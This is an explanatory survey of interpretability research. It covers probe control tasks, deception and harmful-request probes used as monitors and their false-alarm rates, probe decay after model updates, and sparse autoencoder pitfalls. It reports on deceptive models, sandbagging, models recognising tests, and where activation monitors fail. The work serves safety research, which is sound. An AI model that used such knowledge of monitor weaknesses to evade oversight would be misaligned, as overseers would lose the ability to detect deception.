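They frame this as sending a message. Alice has the activations and the correct tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct tag, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so a fair count must include the bits needed to get him one.

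The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends a first small block of tags at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K is the number of possible tags and pᵢ is the probe after i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 words and two possible tags. The first 100 tags cost 1 bit each. If a probe trained on them then gives every correct tag a probability of 0.9, the other 900 cost about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the tags follow no pattern that the probe can find, the total stays near 1,000.

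A second version, the variational code, counts the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term grows as training has to specify the weights more exactly. The second is the average length of the message needed to send the tags y, given the activations x.

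Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In the table, the first number in each pair is for real tags and the second is for random ones. The selectivity column gives the difference between the two accuracies. The code lengths come from the variational version, and the online version gave similar results.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Code length (kilobits) |
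|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | −2.6 | 163 / 267 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 5.6 | 85 / 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 7.9 | 103 / 612 |

The difference is clearest for the word vectors, which contain no information about the sentence. This lowers accuracy on the real tags, because words like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it doesn't affect the random tags. The probe is therefore more accurate on the random tags, and selectivity is negative. The random tags still took over 60% more bits, because the probe had to learn many separate facts to reproduce them. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

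On ELMo's first layer, automatic pruning during training left the probe for real tags with 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags with 272 and 260.

The two measures also differ on which layer is best. Selectivity is highest for the second layer, but the first layer gives the shortest code for real tags. Part of this difference comes from whether the measure includes a control, since the ratio of random to real code length is also slightly higher for the second layer (5.9 against 5.5). The question of which layer represents parts of speech better may not have a single answer.

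Code length shows how much a probe had to learn, even when the probe is powerful, so researchers have less need to rule out powerful probes in advance. The result still depends on the chosen probe and dataset, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field.

### Does a random label isolate the probe?

Pimentel and colleagues, who favor the strongest available probe, object that a lookup table with no learned weights could solve a control task almost perfectly by returning the tag each word had in training. Maximizing selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language. This objection is fair if the goal is to build a good tagger, but weaker if the goal is to measure what the model encodes, because facts memorized by the probe aren't evidence about the model.

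Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about one error. The one-layer network often tagged the word "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate cues for plurals and for names, and so made a distinction that wasn't in ELMo's representations. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network made fewer errors overall and was therefore less misleading. Neither side tested its explanation.

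An experiment by Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raised a more damaging objection. They used the target model itself, the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, as a probe. They gave it a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and read the tag from its prediction of the next token. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only 200 artificial tokens placed before the text. To check what each probe could learn by itself, they repeated the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

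| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity | Real tags, random-weight GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

On the random-weight copy, the prompt probe barely beat the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, so by that test it adds the least of the three probes, although by selectivity it adds the most. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also ran the control task on the random-weight copy. The prompt probe's score fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, the network's from 69.58% to 45.71% and the linear probe's from 48.75% to 35.76%. Control-task scores therefore depend on the model as well as the probe.

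The objection is right that random labels don't isolate the probe. Hewitt and Liang overstated the point when they wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. But their paper also says that the probe has to identify each word from its activation before it can output the right tag, so the probe supplies the tag but depends on the activation for the word. In their results, the linear probe's control accuracy varied with the representation. It was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second.

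This also suggests that the prompt probe can add a lot by itself on the trained GPT-2, despite its low score on the random-weight copy. The random tags were not in GPT-2, so the trained prefix must have learned them, and a score of 74.48% means that it learned a great many. It may have failed on the random-weight copy because it works through GPT-2's own layers, and random layers gave it little to work with. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest something similar and concede that their prefix could still learn a task by itself.

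Their result does undercut one theoretical defense of control tasks. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* argues that randomizing labels is equivalent to randomizing activations, but its proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. Labels fixed by word type are not independent of an activation that reveals the word. The experimental support for the equivalence is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. The paper counts this as agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated just as weakly.

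Selectivity can be negative for a property that the model encodes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies at every checkpoint of two models. Word identity is easy to read from the activations, so control labels based on it were easier to predict than the true labels. Selectivity on both properties still rose steadily during training. A single selectivity figure therefore means little without a description of the control.

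### Controls for today's models

Control tasks that label word types suit properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. Much current probing concerns properties such as whether a line of reasoning is going well. For these properties, the researcher has to work out what shortcut a probe could take, then build a control around it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They copied the activation of each reasoning token into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the activation "recovering" if the second run then gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. They trained 50 linear probes, one for each combination of task and model, to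 predict the label for new questions.

The likely shortcut here is position. Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could score fairly well by detecting position alone. Two controls test for this. One gives all activations at the same position a single random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying positions. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a failed one, with 0.5 for guessing.

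| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Labels shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, one random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, shuffled within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Knowing each position's success rate therefore hardly helps, so the probes must be using something else. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but one of those results is uninformative. Qwen's probe on a causal judgment task scored 0.524, close to guessing, and its selectivity of 0.042 was positive only because the control scored below 0.5.

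A probe that only recognized easy questions would also beat the control, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and questions. These figures therefore rule out only position as an explanation.

Other recent controls vary in how much they test. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way classification, and average accuracy across 13 models fell to 0.332, about chance. That is reassuring about errors in the setup, but even a probe with an enormous capacity to memorize would score at chance on new examples, since shuffled labels follow no rule. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between texts, which preserved any pattern linked to position. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the letters in words, used no control task. It tested its probe only on words absent from training, so memorizing the training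 words would not help.

A control can still change a conclusion about a current model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used two-layer networks as probes to look for correct answers in the activations of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a task about the typical colors of objects, the probes put the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. The control task showed that six such results were false positives, because the probes had relied on how often each answer occurred.

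### What high selectivity proves

High selectivity means that a probe predicts the real labels much more accurately than arbitrary labels tied to the same words or positions. The same probe with the same data couldn't do nearly as well by memorizing, so the activations must be organized at least partly in a way that matches the property. Barez and colleagues go slightly further and take high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable if the control accounts for the shortcuts that matter, but researchers can design controls only for shortcuts they have thought of.

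Even when a probe hasn't memorized its answers, its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task because it never varied. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The key words in the probe's test sentences hadn't appeared in its training, so it couldn't have memorized them.

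Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors. In a related experiment, starting from random vectors instead lowered the accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Models evidently contain information that their task doesn't require, and a perfectly selective probe would still detect it.

How easily a property can be extracted may be a somewhat better guide to whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the model's predictions were more likely to agree with properties that were easier to extract, as measured by shorter code lengths. That is only a correlation, so showing that the model uses a property still requires an intervention.

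Mehrafarin and Konstas did intervene. For each question, they rotated the activation just before the immediate answer toward a direction built from that question's own recovering and failed activations. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even though one linear probe per task could tell the two kinds of activation apart.

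## How often do linear probes raise false alarms?

A linear probe can raise false alarms even though it can do little computing of its own. An auditor who uses a probe as an alarm picks a threshold and treats any score above it as a warning. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of real cases that score above it, and the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that do.

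A probe can raise false alarms because it learned something that merely correlated with the property in its training examples, or because the data or the model has changed since the probe was trained. A probe can also correctly detect information in an activation and still mislead the auditor if the model doesn't use that information.

### A deception probe on new data

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, got unusually good results. They told Llama-3.3-70B to play either an honest or a deceptive person, then added a simple factual statement. They trained the probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

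The tests were very different from this training data. In one, the model played a stock trader that concealed its use of inside information. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would raise a false alarm, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Its AUROC was at least 0.96, meaning that it scored a random deceptive response above a random honest one at least 96% of the time.

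In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. They trained on about 200 facts and tested on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses. The mean AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, it was 0.374, so the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. These figures don't include false positive rates, but when AUROC is near 0.5, a threshold low enough to catch most lies will usually flag a large share of honest answers too.

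The activations contained usable information, but the original probe's direction didn't carry over. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best instruction for each dataset gave a mean score of 0.797, but the researchers chose those instructions after seeing the test results, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of deception to expect would do worse.

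### What the probe learned instead

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. According to Natarajan and colleagues, follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, and another study concluded that similar classifiers mostly separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. A probe that did this would flag fiction as well as many lies.

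A probe can score perfectly on new topics without detecting lying itself. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe on a small Qwen model that was trained on lies about geography and then separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But all the lies followed the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template. Testing it on lies in a different format would show whether it had.

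*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) fits linear classifiers to 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, using activations with up to several thousand dimensions. A linear classifier can separate 48 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels, unless the points are arranged in some special way, so accuracy on the training prompts proves nothing. The paper therefore also trains "null probes" on pairs of unrelated topics, such as food and technology. If those do equally well, the political probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to political content.

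Measuring a false positive rate also requires correct labels, which are hard to get for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often named AI researchers, including safety researchers. A probe that separates these transcripts from ordinary chats could be detecting that the model recognizes a test.

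In another case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. The usual labeling rule would count "I am Qwen" as a lie. But they found it very hard to convince Gemini that it wasn't Qwen, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed. If so, the statement is mislabeled and a probe should not flag it.

Even a few wrong labels matter at low error rates. Let f be a probe's true false positive rate, d its detection rate and m the share of "honest" test cases that are really deceptive. Then

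measured false positive rate = (1 − m)f + md

Suppose a probe flags 1% of honest responses and 95% of deceptive ones. If 1% of the responses labeled "honest" are actually deceptive, the measured false alarm rate is 1.94%, nearly double the true rate. Wrong labels among the "deceptive" responses distort the detection rate instead. If 30% of those responses are actually role-play, and the probe flags role-play at the same rate as other honest text, the measured detection rate falls from 95% to about 67%.

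Small test sets add further uncertainty. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested OpenAI probes for violent content on passages that experts had labeled by hand, 222 with violence and 300 without. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of nonviolent passages in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 300.

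### Probes on real traffic

Companies already use probes to catch harmful requests, and the false positive rate depends heavily on what counts as an innocent request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and tested them on different data, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They chose each threshold on separate validation data by minimizing a weighted error in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than a missed attack.

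Two of the probes are linear and differ mainly in how they combine scores from individual tokens. One averages the scores over the whole text. The other keeps a running average that favors recent tokens,

mⱼ = ½sⱼ + ½mⱼ₋₁

where sⱼ is the score of token j, and takes the highest value that m reaches. The table compares them with a nonlinear probe that AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, designed, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text instead of the activations.

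| | Linear, average | Linear, highest running average | Nonlinear | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives (%)** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Harmless short security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks detected (%)** | | | | |
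| Short prompts | 86.3 | 88.6 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Conversations | 36.7 | 94.6 | 68.0 | 86.5 |
| Very long prompts | 0.9 | 98.3 | 95.2 | 93.9 |

Both linear probes have a false positive rate of about 1% on ordinary prompts, but on harmless conversations about security the rate is 8% for one and 75% for the other. These figures match 5 and 46 out of 61 conversations, so they are rough. When the probe averages over a very long prompt, a short attack hardly affects the score, and the probe misses 99% of such attacks. Using the highest value instead fixes this, but it gives a long harmless conversation many chances to cross the threshold and trigger a false alarm.

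In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system for detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe uses activations from every layer of the target model. The researchers trained the probe on synthetic conversations labeled by a larger classifier. For testing, they set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In about 7,000 exchanges from testers trying to get past the safeguards, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the 0.1% flag rate doesn't hold for every group of users.

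In the version that Anthropic tried on live traffic in December 2025, an alarm from the probe only triggered a second check by a small language model. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to this check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second check confirmed fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms. If nearly all of the traffic was harmless, the probe's own false positive rate was about 5.5%. That rate is acceptable when each alarm only requires a little more computation, but it wouldn't be if each one blocked a user.

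### A million conversations, a hundred deceptive ones

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but its cost depends on how rare the real cases are. Suppose an auditor screens a million conversations, of which 100 are truly deceptive, with a probe that has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 95%:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are true: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

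The auditor would have to read about 106 flagged conversations to find one that is deceptive. Even if the probe caught every deceptive conversation, only 1% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Yet on a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive conversations, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be true.

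A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were fully independent, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. But two probes trained on the same examples will probably both flag the novelist.

Long tasks make false alarms more likely, because the probe can raise one at every turn. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitoring in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. A language model labeled false claims by comparing each agent's report with what the agent had done. The researchers trained a probe on such transcripts and on synthetic dialogues. On 37 test transcripts with false claims and 295 without, the probe's AUROC was 0.979.

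| False positives per harmless turn | Transcripts with false claims detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

A probe with an excellent AUROC can thus still miss four out of five cases at a strict threshold. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms at different turns were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and a rate of 5% would flag 56%. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these percentages.

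Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash process transcripts from the Gemini agents that made the false claims, and the probe read only GLM's activations. It can therefore pick up signs of falsehood that are visible in a transcript, but not anything contained only in the agents' own activations.

### When the model changes

A probe's weights correspond to particular directions in the activations, and further training can move information to other directions. Duan (2026) measured this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using linear probes that detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained each probe on at most about 700 prompts with the original version of Gemma-2-2B or Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes.

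Storing a model's weights with less precision lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least. Across all updates, the typical harmful-prompt probe's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. That last figure is uncertain because each test set had at most about 150 negative prompts, so one or two of them determine the 1% threshold.

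AUROC can understate the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold could produce far more false alarms.

The damage is often repairable without new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map A that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones. In general, such a map can also include a shift c, which makes it affine. The old probe then computes

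w · (Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · h + (w · c + b)

The right-hand side is another linear probe, with new weights and a new constant. In a targeted test of 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair, and for all 111, realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations failed.

Probes can quickly become outdated as a model continues training. Dingeto (2026) reports in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of unlabeled activations restored them in every case. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or skewed the activation space.

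Realignment works only if the activations still contain the information. When Dingeto trained a model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions, newly trained probes lost accuracy as well, so there was nothing to realign. An auditor can check whether the information remains by training a new probe, but this requires labeled data.

### Removing a direction and watching the behavior

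A probe can correctly detect information that the model hardly uses. If a probe finds "this looks like a test" in a model's activations, an auditor who concludes that the model is behaving well because of the test could be wrong, since the model might behave the same way without that information. Dingeto produced a clear case of this in Pythia-160M. Extra training kept chosen words readable from one layer, and new probes detected them with AUROCs of 0.95 or higher, but replacing the activations at that layer barely changed the model's behavior.

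The deletion test for use goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2021), a study of BERT by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues. Deleting one probe's direction is rarely enough, because a second probe can often find the same property along another direction. The full procedure is therefore:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and delete the component of every activation along its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
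3. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and measure how its output changes.
5. Delete the same number of random directions from the original activations and measure again.

Deleting any direction can damage a model, so the damage is evidence that the model used the probed property only if it exceeds the damage from deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model's word predictions depended on that property.

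For a deception probe, the test would compare how often the model lies in a fixed set of scenarios before and after the deletion. If the rate doesn't change, the probe's directions probably weren't driving the lies. A drop is harder to interpret. If the probe had learned to detect role-play instead of deception, deleting its directions might stop the model from playing the trader at all, which would end the lies too. The procedure also removes only what linear probes can find, so the model may still use a nonlinear copy of the information.

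### What linearity prevents

A linear probe can't compute an XOR or invent details, which is an advantage when testing whether the target model computed something. But linearity doesn't prevent the false alarms described here, because their causes lie outside the probe. Training examples can contain misleading correlates, new users or new training can cause a shift, and the target model determines whether information gets used. A more powerful probe can have all of these problems too, and it may find more correlates to learn.

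Restricting a probe to a weighted sum can even cause false alarms. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for a typical amount of talk about software exploits and 3 for hostile intent, with a threshold of 5. An attack scores 6 and a harmless security question scores 3. A harmless conversation with twice as much talk about exploits also scores 6, and the alarm goes off. A nonlinear probe can cap the points x that each property adds:

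min(x, 3) = x − max(0, x − 3)

Then no amount of talk about exploits is enough by itself to raise an alarm. Something like this may partly explain why the nonlinear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested raised fewer false alarms than either linear probe on ordinary prompts and on both kinds of harmless security text, though its different way of combining tokens may also have helped. On very long harmless prompts, the linear probe that averages its scores raised fewer false alarms than the nonlinear one, but it missed nearly every attack in prompts of that length. In these tests, a linear probe was therefore not the best choice, at least for an auditor who wants a reliable alarm and doesn't need to know whether the model or the probe did the computing.

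## Do sparse dictionaries avoid false findings?

Many of a linear probe's false findings come from labeled examples that trained it to detect the wrong thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labeled examples, because it is trained only to reconstruct activations from a few features. But turning "feature 20,417, strength 3.2" into a statement about the model takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a false finding. Training has to produce a dictionary. Then a person or a language model has to work out what the feature responds to, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly, and write a label.

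### What the training loss rewards

SAE training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², while keeping the code sparse through either the penalty λ‖c‖₁ or a hard cutoff. This loss does not measure what the target model uses. Researchers hope that the lowest-loss way to reconstruct the activations uses the model's own concepts, but this can fail even in a tiny example.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, s and w, each of length 1. The activation for "sun" is s, and the activation for "short" is s + w. Two dictionaries can rebuild both perfectly:

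| | Directions s and w | Directions s and (s + w)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding error | 0 | 0 |
| Code for "sun" | s at strength 1 | s at strength 1 |
| Code for "short" | s and w, each at strength 1 | Merged direction at strength 1.41 |
| Penalty for "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The first dictionary matches the model, but the second has the lower loss. The second also needs only one active feature for "short", so a hard cutoff favors it too. Its feature for s fires (has a strength above zero) on "sun" but not on "short".

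*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an SAE feature that fired on most tokens that begin with S. Anyone looking at its examples would have labeled it "starts with S". That label would have been misleading, because the feature did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe could detect its first letter. A separate feature for "short" had absorbed that information. The paper calls this feature absorption and describes it as a likely consequence of rewarding sparsity.

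Absorption makes an SAE miss cases, and it also makes the feature's label false. The label "starts with S" would need a list of exceptions to be accurate, and nobody has that list. A feature labeled "deception" could likewise fail to activate on one common kind of deception, and its strongest examples would not show this.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses linear probes to measure absorption. It looks for tokens where a probe classifies the first letter correctly but the SAE's main features for that letter miss it and other features compensate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that absorption increased as SAEs got wider (more features in the dictionary) and sparser (fewer active at a time). Some of the sparsest SAEs had no real feature for a letter, and the closest candidates fired on only 9% to 70% of tokens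 starting with that letter.

### Same data, different features

Different dictionaries can also have the same loss. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with six features could place its directions at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, or at 30°, 90°, 150° and so on. By symmetry, both dictionaries have the same loss, but their features respond to different activations and could get different labels. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, points out more generally that infinitely many dictionaries can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

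Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the result depends on chance. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

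Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

A feature that appears in only one run may still be real. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of when it fired. The feature matched to it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so the second SAE had probably missed a real pattern. Agreement between runs also depends on the design of the SAEs. Those with the ‖c‖₁ penalty agreed more than those with a hard cutoff, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in both runs.

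*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) partly defends sparse dictionaries. The features that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable features each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. They also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions in each run, much as the six directions in the example always lie on the same circle.

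An auditor can therefore train a second SAE and put more trust in the features that appear in both. Retraining won't expose absorption, though, because the loss favors it in every run. A stable dictionary also doesn't guarantee stable readings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the codes often differ between runs even when the dictionaries look similar.

### Good scores without the true features

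Nobody knows a real model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity, and measured the rebuilding quality as

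explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally look like a success. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were the most frequent ones, so an auditor looking for a rare one would probably miss it.

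Recovery is better under easier conditions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect recovery with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, as long as λ was in the right range. It is unclear which of the two experiments is closer to a real language model.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. The first had random decoder directions that never changed. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

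| | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Best single feature as a classifier | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The classifier row gives the average accuracy of the one feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing feature strengths can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

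Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline matches on all of them. In their statistical tests across three model layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature classifiers and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The baseline that keeps directions near their random start is also only partly random, since a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder trains freely.

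The classifier scores are still a serious concern, because completely random directions reached 0.692, only 0.029 below the trained SAE. These SAEs have 73,728 features, so some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who searches the dictionary for the best "sentiment feature" will find one that scores fairly well even if training never produced a feature for sentiment.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

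Heap and colleagues randomized the target model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A Llama model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge which marked words in new texts had activated the feature.

For the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence. Smaller models showed a clearer gap between trained and random weights.

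In one random network, a feature fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its label described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Another fired on "Christian", including in "Hans Christian Anderson", and its label mentioned religion and technology. A random network still gives each word a consistent activation, so an SAE can find a real feature that detects the word, but the label describes a concept the network never learned.

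Heap and colleagues could separate trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, this spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words that a single label accurately described. In random networks, features continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. SAEs can therefore find abstract concepts in trained models, but an average label score doesn't show whether they have.

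Méloux and colleagues propose turning such comparisons into a routine statistical test. An auditor would run the same analysis on the real network and on B randomized copies, count the number b of copies that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

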